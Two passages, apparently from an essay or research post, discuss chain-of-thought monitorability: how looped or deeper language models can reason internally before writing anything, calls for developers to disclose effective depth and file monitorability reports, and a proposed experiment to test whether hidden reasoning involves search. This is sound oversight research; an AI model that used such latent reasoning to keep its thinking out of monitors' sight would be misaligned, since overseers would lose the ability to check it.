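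This kind of training is most promising where a model could write its reasoning down but no longer does. It can lead the model to write more, but the model can still work something out before the first word. Greater depth adds to that ability, so developers have reason to disclose effective depth and the range of iteration counts they allow. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper that Pachocki co-wrote, had already urged developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability. It also requested monitorability reports, and according to Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, the EU's code of practice has developers file these with the EU's AI Office.

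These figures can't show whether the hidden steps include search, but a small change to the tests could provide some evidence. Researchers could give looped and unlooped versions of a model two kinds of problem to solve without written reasoning: following a marked chain of eight links, and finding an eight-link route through a graph with several wrong turns. If looping helped only with the marked chains, the extra hidden reasoning would probably not be search. If it also helped with the unmarked routes, researchers would have reason to look for competing routes in the latent state and to check that the model wasn't just spreading outward from the start.
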